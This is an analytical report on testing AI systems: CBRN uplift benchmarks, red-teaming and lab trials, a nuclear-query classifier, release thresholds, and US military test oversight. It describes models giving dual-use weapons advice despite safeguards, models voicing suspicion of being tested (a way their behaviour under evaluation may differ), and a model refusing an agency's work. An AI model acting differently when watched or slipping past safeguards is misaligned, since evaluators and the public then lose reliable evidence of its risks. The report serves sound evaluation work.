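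They suggest relying on the design of the whole plant for safety instead, much as run-time assurance does for a drone. For example, AI might choose a pump's speed while an ordinary controller blocks anything outside 80 to 100 per cent. If engineers can show that the reactor is safe at every speed in that range, and however quickly the speed changes, a faulty AI can waste electricity but can't endanger anyone through the pump. Independent backups add further protection. Such limits wouldn't solve the turbine problem, because each decision to postpone maintenance could be acceptable on its own.

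The paper also considers reactor operators, who learn to trust gauges that are predictable and usually easy to check against other instruments. If they trust AI in the same way, they may fall into automation bias. Designers may need to display the AI's uncertainty and add alarms for questionable performance, and operators need training in how to take back control.

In 2024 the regulators reported that the industry had little experience of using AI for safety and security, and they didn't expect nuclear-specific AI standards soon. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, has published a technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, but any binding rules would have to come from national regulators. Approval in one of the three countries doesn't guarantee approval in the others. A company that wants to use AI in a control room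 can start with the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identify where they don't fit AI, and propose a safeguard for each gap.

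## How are general-purpose models tested for help with CBRN weapons?

When testers question a general-purpose model about CBRN weapons, a high score is a bad result, unlike in a test of a gas detector. Nobody is allowed to ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so testers measure something safer and infer the danger from that. The table lists the main kinds of test, starting with the one that usually provides the weakest evidence.

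| Test | What testers measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Whether a model answers expert questions correctly | The user, practical skill and materials |
| Expert red-teaming | The most dangerous help a specialist can get from a model | What a beginner would get, and what a search engine would have provided |
| Controlled uplift trial | How much better people do with a model than without one | Obtaining materials and, in most trials, practical work |
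| Classified assessment | Whether a model's answers come close to secret weapons knowledge | Usually any result that outsiders can check |

Classified assessment could provide the strongest evidence, because the assessors know what a weapon requires. None of these tests measures intent. The volunteers in an uplift trial don't want to hurt anyone, so the results can indicate what a malicious person might manage, but not how many such people there are.

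### Knowledge benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, and the latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models clearly know a great deal, but an expert wrote each question and decided which details to include. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter.

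In October 2026 Scale AI, which also built NDM Bench, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its research agreement with CAISSI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions, each of which could serve either legitimate research or someone planning harm. More than 30 models averaged about 50 per cent, and the best reached about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on such tasks alone and about 48 per cent with a model. This is a large gain, but Sehwag does not report the number of participants or a margin of error.

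The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that no model could have been trained on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

DualChem also tested whether models recognize risky questions and how they respond. The models often identified a question as dual-use, meaning the answer could help or harm, and then answered it anyway. They rated the danger of questions, but their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't.

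A model isn't always wrong to answer a question it has recognized as risky, because nearly everyone who asks about chemistry is a student or a chemist. A bigger worry is that refusal depends only weakly on how dangerous the question is. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of questions. If these are the most dangerous 10 per cent, the refusals prevent a lot of harm and hinder research only modestly. If the model refuses at random, it answers 90 per cent of the most dangerous questions and refuses 10 per cent of the legitimate ones.

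### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists use their knowledge to draw out the most dangerous help a model will give. Several biosecurity experts who do this work for AI companies said that chatbots had given them detailed advice relevant to biological weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one model "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Its developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

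Relman's experience illustrates the main strength of red-teaming: a specialist can follow up on information the model gives unprompted, while a benchmark contains only the questions its writers thought of. But a specialist also recognizes and ignores wrong answers, which a beginner can't do. Red-teaming usually has no comparison group either, so the companies could be right that a search engine would have found the same information. One alarming conversation therefore shows that a model can produce dangerous advice, but not how much that advice would help an ordinary user.

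### Do people plan better with a model?

In a controlled trial, researchers give some people a model and others only a search engine, then compare the results. The think tank RAND ran an early trial with models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference between the groups' plans.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that covered all four CBRN fields. A team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran it before a model's release. None of the participants were experts, but those in three of the fields had taken at least one relevant college-level course. The researchers gave them scenarios and had them write attack plans, which specialists graded without knowing who had used a model. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was both statistically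 significant and large enough to matter.

The specialists rated some of the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Both findings can hold because a model that explains something as well as an expert still adds little if people can do about as well with a search engine. The team also didn't rule out uplift in the other three fields, since a real improvement can be too small or too variable to confirm.

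Some participants wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with one on the second. This part of the design is weaker because no group revised its plans without a model, so part of any rise in a plan's score might have come from a second day's thought. The comparison between participants who had a model from the start and those who started without one avoids this problem.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much greater uplift when novices answered biology questions on a computer. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts had worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

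The paper reports that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is probably an odds ratio, because the paper also describes the largest gain on a single benchmark as about fourfold. An odds ratio of 4.16 would take a novice from 20 per cent correct to 51 per cent, which is still a big improvement. However, only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 did the programming tasks.

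The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices asked poor questions or failed to recognize good answers, so a benchmark score can overstate what a beginner gets from a model. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. That figure is worrying but imprecise, because it depends on what each person considered difficult.

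### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

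Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 per cent) who had only the internet. One more success in the model group would have made the numbers equal, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At rates as low as those they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

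Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks to get a better estimate. They calculated that a model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could make success anything from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers put the probability that models help at all at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

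The results were clearer for the intermediate steps. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone work teaches laboratory technique better than reading instructions does.

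The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a malicious group would have to arrange without attracting attention, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask people for help, while a malicious group could do both and take longer. Five people still completed the core sequence without AI, so inexperience alone doesn't stop everyone.

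### Would newer models do better?

The two main explanations for the small effect are that some skills may be hard to learn from text and that the models may have given bad advice. Better models would fix the second problem but might do little about the first.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task started with a planning step that required only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and that only 29 had used a plan that could work, of whom 12 succeeded.

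This makes the practical work look easier, because 12 successes among 29 people is a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among 56. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as evidence about current models. But it doesn't show how much the improved advice would help novices in a laboratory, and no similar randomized trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

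Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. A company that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait for such a trial, so it has to rely on faster but weaker tests.

### A nuclear filter tested without secrets

People who know which answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous often can't tell the company developing the model. NNSA, which runs the US warhead programme, started red-teaming Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the testing took place in a top-secret environment and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

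The two organizations later built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic says they tested it without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used the agency's examples to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the program, and they repeated the process.

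The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed weapons questions, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been concerning (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent even with no false alarms in 80 prompts.

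Real users rarely ask about building nuclear weapons, so even a low false-alarm rate matters here, as it did for the gas detector in the railway station. But a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time rather than causing an evacuation.

The classifier produced false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second program, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

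Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well with real users but published no error rates for them. Conversations the classifier misses are especially hard to count because they go unnoticed. The red-teamers wrote deliberately concerning prompts, which may have been easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to hide their purpose. Anthropic could better estimate how many conversations the classifier misses by planting disguised prompts in ordinary traffic, much as an army can plant wrong recommendations among its analysts' work.

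### From test results to thresholds

Developers use thresholds to turn test results into decisions about release. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace scarce experts and so help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company found that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic also treats the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

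In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. Under this approach, a developer can treat a model as dangerous without proof that it is, but needs evidence that the model is harmless before relaxing its safeguards. The laboratory trial can't provide that evidence, because its results are compatible with a 2.6-fold improvement.

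OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also link release decisions to risk thresholds, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the companies differ substantially in how they define and test those thresholds. Two models that both passed may therefore have met quite different standards.

Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgement when it decided, in its latest assessment, that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the company's November 2026 account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

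thezvi agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. This is a fair criticism. If a feasibility score of 7 would trigger the threshold and a 4 would not, Anthropic could publish the number before the next test. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a later decision reflects a better model or a change in the company's standards. Anthropic also revised the definition of this threshold during 2026, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records, which makes decisions harder to compare over time.

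*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the tests on Mythos 5.1, also accepts that the model probably fell short of CB-2. Its reviewers object that the judgement depended on so few people. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model might have scored higher with more resources, so the test may have understated what a determined user could get from the model.

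Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicions of being tested than Anthropic's other recent models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict what the models will do in ordinary use. In CBRN tests, a model that suspects a test might give worse or more cautious answers than it would give a real user.

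### What safeguards cost and miss

Anthropic restricts access to keep dangerous help from the general public. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research requests and passes them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Scientists whose organizations pass vetting can use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

These filters also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 later had about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the second cut came on top of the first, about 9 of every 100 original blocks remain (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09).

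Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. This could be true, because most of the blocks removed in Fable 5.2 may have been false alarms. But testers can't check the claim by counting blocks alone. They also have to measure how many harmful requests get through, which requires skilled attackers.

A safeguard can fail because nobody switched it on. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters' test scores were therefore irrelevant to those 133 million chats, though this doesn't mean that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

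In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). This wording doesn't establish whether the scientists intended to make a weapon. The case shows why testing models only with novices isn't enough. A trained scientist can ask better questions and spot bad answers, and so may get more practical help from the same model.

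### Are the tests too alarming or too lenient?

Sceptics argue that getting good answers from a model is far from building a working weapon. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, stresses how hard it is to move from theory to practice. Biological attacks are also very rare. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, notes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do seldom have the expertise and resources. Some scientists also worry that tighter restrictions would slow medical research.

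Other critics think the tests are too reassuring. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of practical experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. thezvi doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a sudden jump in capability before release.

Sceptics are right that high benchmark scores don't show that a model will help novices in the laboratory. Models answered virology questions better than experts, but in the laboratory trial they made no clear difference to whether novices finished. The trial isn't grounds for dismissing the risk from current models, though, because it was too small to rule out a substantial effect and much of the bad advice came from models that companies have since replaced.

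The two sides also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that without AI a successful attack would happen once every 100 years on average, and that models make success 1.4 times as likely. The average time between successful attacks would then fall to about 71 years, or to 38 years at the top of the trial's interval (2.62 times). These figures are only an illustration, because the trial measured laboratory tasks rather than attacks. Someone who expects such an attack to kill dozens of people might accept the added risk in return for faster medical research, while someone who expects it to kill millions would not.

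Researchers would learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with current models than from another benchmark, but the trial would have to be much larger. If 6.6 per cent of people with only the internet finish, researchers need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which is about four times as many participants as in 2025. They would need fewer if they made intermediate steps the main outcome, since far more people reach those.

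## Who tests military AI, and how independent are they?

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed its CBRN thresholds, and outside reviewers can criticize the decision but can't reverse it. In the US military, several organizations test or audit AI systems, and they answer to different people.

| Tester | Answers to | Test data | Power over fielding | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
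| Vendor | Its owners | Collects its own | Can withhold its product | Chooses what to release |
| Programme office | The department's purchasing officials | Gets much of it from the vendor | Can ask for more time | Needs the department's consent |
| Service test agency | Its own military service | Runs its own trials | Advises the officials who decide | Needs the department's consent |
| DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office | The defense secretary and Congress | Relies largely on the services' trials | Approves test plans and gives advice | Reports to Congress every year |
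| GAO, the congressional auditor | Congress | Asks the department for records and interviews | None | Publishes its reports |

The differences matter most when a test goes badly. Suppose an April test shows that the vehicle tool finds only 60 per cent of tanks at dusk. The company that built it expects its final payment in June and wants the money on time. The programme manager has promised the tool to a brigade and may decide to fix the problem in the next version. The service's test agency has less at stake, but the service's leaders may also want the tool soon. Even if all of them act in good faith, the brigade can receive a tool with a weakness that nobody has explained to it.

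### What makes a tester independent?

A tester needs a separate reporting line, so that people who want the tool fielded can't punish an unwelcome result. Congress gave DOT&E one when it created the office in 1983, after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office answers directly to the defense secretary and Congress, according to an August letter from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). This protects the office from programme managers and the military services, but not from the secretary.

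Testers also need their own data. If they have only the clips the company chose, they can check the company's calculations but not whether the tool works in conditions the clips leave out, such as dusk. DOT&E depends on others for data, because the services run the trials and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, manages the raw test data.

DOT&E has limited power to delay fielding. It can hold up an inadequate trial by refusing to approve the test plan, but other officials decide whether to buy and field the weapon, and they may accept a known weakness. That is often reasonable, since a brigade may prefer a tool that fails at dusk to no tool at all. DOT&E's power to publish its findings matters in these cases, because officials find it harder to ignore a weakness that Congress has read about.

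The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted annual report. All the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers asked why and demanded that the reports be restored. Congress may still have its copies, but a journalist or a soldier's family would have much more trouble finding them.

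More independence isn't always better, because an outside tester who arrives at the end knows less about the tool than its engineers, and faults cost more to fix by then. GAO found in December 2025 that the department's test policies largely did not provide for involving testers early in the programmes that account for most weapons spending. Testers who join early learn more but may become reluctant to condemn a design they helped shape. A programme therefore needs some testers who know the system well and others who have no stake in it.

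### The 2025 cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also gave contracting officials seven days to end contractor support. Hegseth expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year. A Pentagon spokesman told DefenseScoop that the decision removed redundancy, returned the office to its role under the law and placed more trust in the military services.

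GAO audited the results. The staff counts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) cover authorized civilian posts. The totals below are sums of the report's rows.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
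| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports usually give a larger starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The lawmakers also cite 126, from GAO's briefing slides. The extra 37 may be posts in units that the reorganization abolished. One of those units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). All the sources report that 30 posts remained in June 2025.

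Cyber assessment has since regained nearly all its posts, but the land unit, which would presumably oversee an army's vehicle tool, has 5 of its original 19.

DOT&E also has fewer programmes to oversee. Its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts (265 / 89) to 5.8 in June 2025 (173 / 30), then fell to 3.8 by January 2026 (173 / 45). This is a crude measure of workload, because the posts include administrative staff but not the contractors DOT&E lost.

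The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap in expertise. Ending the support contract also interrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work.

The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal to two-star generals in dealings with the services. Lower-ranking action officers now do those jobs alongside their own. An official two grades lower may well find it harder to tell a general that a favourite weapon isn't ready.

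GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not report a case of this happening. The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. Many weapons take years to test and field, so few problems could have surfaced by June 2026, and the office that would document them has half its former staff. The action officers have an interest in a larger office, but the interruption to test data and the loss of programmes from the list are on record.

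### Fast-track programmes

Weapons can also reach soldiers through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track pathway that skips some of the traditional purchasing steps and gets much less attention from DOT&E. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. These figures cover all weapons, not only those with AI, although software that changes every few months is an obvious candidate for a fast-track pathway.

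The services can still run their own trials of the other 95 programmes, some of which may be too small or simple to need more. But DOT&E's action officers fear that the services could choose the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The law doesn't expressly put these programmes under DOT&E's oversight, and GAO suggested that Congress consider changing this.

### What has Congress required?

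Congress has so far responded mainly by asking for money and reports. According to the lawmakers' letter, Section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. The protection is fairly weak, because the secretary who ordered the cuts also makes the first judgement about how much is enough. Instructions accompanying the 2026 spending law also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not submitted the report by May.

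The 2027 act could go further. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported in late November that negotiators were still working on the text, so any testing provisions in either version could still change or disappear. A short amendment adding fast-track programmes to DOT&E's list would answer one of GAO's questions, but the office would also need staff to monitor them.

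### GAO's survey of AI projects

GAO's October 2026 report surveyed ten AI projects. Six of the teams had identified risks in using the AI in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. The report also found the problems described earlier, with mismatched requirements in four projects and uncertain monitoring in three.

That last result is probably the most reassuring of the three, because any targeting aid has operational risks and a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. The other four projects may carry little risk or be at an early stage, or their teams may not have looked properly.

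The principles are set out in a 2021 memorandum, which is not a binding instruction. The Responsible AI Division, which helps projects apply them, had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A working council that lets different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

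The division doesn't test weapons, but without its advice a project office may write a contract that gives testers no access to training data or field records. GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and act on the vacancies, and the department agreed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The department had done neither by 22 October. Some commands still use the principles. In November the Air Force's materiel command published a strategy that directs its staff to follow them, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

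### A board that can waive test rules

Hegseth had set out the department's priorities in January in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). (The Defense Department has used that name for itself since September 2025.) The strategy orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding, and lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where they occur. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

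The board's power to waive requirements covers much of the testing described so far. Congress created DOT&E by law, so the board can't abolish it. But the operational-testing manual is department policy, and on a plain reading of the strategy, the board could let a programme skip the manual's independent test set or its plan for monitoring after fielding. Some waivers would be sensible, for example where two offices demand the same cybersecurity test. Outsiders could judge how the board uses this power if it published each waiver with its reasons, perhaps leaving out the weapon's name.

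The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is responsible for setting up this board. The department's chief AI office, which runs the effort to speed up adoption, now reports to him too, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Whoever holds his post also takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. One official is therefore responsible for adopting AI quickly, waiving rules that slow it down and doing part of the safety review. A separate reporting line is meant to prevent this kind of conflict, though he might do all three jobs fairly.

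The strategy also requires the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat earlier trials. Testers would have more time if vendors gave them models before release, as some already do for civilian government evaluators, and automated tests could cover much of the routine work. A trial with a real staff would be much harder to fit in, because analysts need to use a new model for weeks before testers can tell whether the analysts have begun to trust it too much.

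Hegseth does want feedback from users. Under the strategy, operators get AI tools early, report problems within days and receive updates quickly. This would reveal some faults that a laboratory would miss, such as a screen that is unreadable in sunlight. But operators can't report mistakes they don't notice, such as when the vehicle tool misses a tank under a net and the analyst relies on its output.

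### What does NSPM-11 mean by assurance?

President Trump's June memorandum on national-security AI, NSPM-11, ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The memorandum makes assurance one of four pillars of policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It calls for "rigorous" measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It also orders a plan for secure computing facilities that should include an AI test range for national-security uses.

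The memorandum required the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods to two White House officials within 120 days, by 3 October. Common methods would help testers compare systems. But the memorandum gives DOT&E no part in writing them and allows the officials to keep some of them classified.

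Its definition of robustness requires a system to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this means a tool approved only for daylight would have to perform to some level at night. Testers could reasonably read it as requiring the tool to fail safely, for instance by switching off its boxes at dusk.

Much of the assurance pillar concerns control over vendors. It requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule on changes is useful for validation because an unannounced update can make every earlier test result out of date.

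The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum does contain real testing obligations, but their value will depend on who carries them out.

### Is speed worth the risk?

Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race over military AI and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Roughly, he would accept more disappointing purchases so that troops don't go without weapons they need. The argument is strongest in cases such as drone defence, where soldiers may die while a better system waits for approval. GAO's criticism of the department's test policies also partly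 supports his argument, since testing that begins late can delay a weapon without improving it much.

The critics reply that untested weapons are also an operational risk. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts to DOT&E "reckless and damaging". In September, he and two other senators wrote that recent events had made them increasingly concerned that agencies were putting adopting AI ahead of governing it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing, because soldiers need to know a system's limits to use it well.

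People who want to field weapons quickly and people who want to test them fully first can both be right, but about different weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system would save two soldiers a month and a full operational test takes six months, so 12 soldiers would die during the wait. The system has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100 people, and the test has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. On average the test saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 lives, so the army should field the system at once. If the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, the test saves 15 lives and the army should wait. The people at risk may also differ, since delay mostly endangers soldiers while a targeting fault may mostly kill civilians.

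Neither side has published estimates like these for a real system. The lawmakers asked for the analysis behind the DOT&E cuts and wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no justification. Critics have not identified a weapon that failed because of the cuts. The Minab strike doesn't establish such a link. Unnamed officials said that staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but Maven began years before the cuts, and nobody has shown that a fully staffed DOT&E would have caught the misunderstanding.

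The lapse of the responsible-AI council is probably the best evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and oversight. The department avoided some meetings, but four of its components reported problems that those meetings could have eased. The evidence is limited, and GAO did not measure how much time the components lost.

An army can also choose an option between fielding a tool immediately and waiting six months. It could give the tool to two battalions for drone defence, withhold it from units near civilian airfields and run the operational test in the meantime. DOT&E could monitor such a trial closely if it had the staff available and the programme was on its oversight list.

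### The dispute with Anthropic

The department also disagrees with one of its vendors about who may set limits on AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States. Talks broke down early in 2026. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from the department's contracts and bars contractors from using them in their work for the department.

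He issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

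The two results are less contradictory than they look. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the second law doesn't require them. The dissenting judge thought the law does require bad motives.

The department argues that it can't depend on a tool that may refuse to work. It gave the court evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. A refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was deployed, but that the court found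 it sufficient that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refusals.

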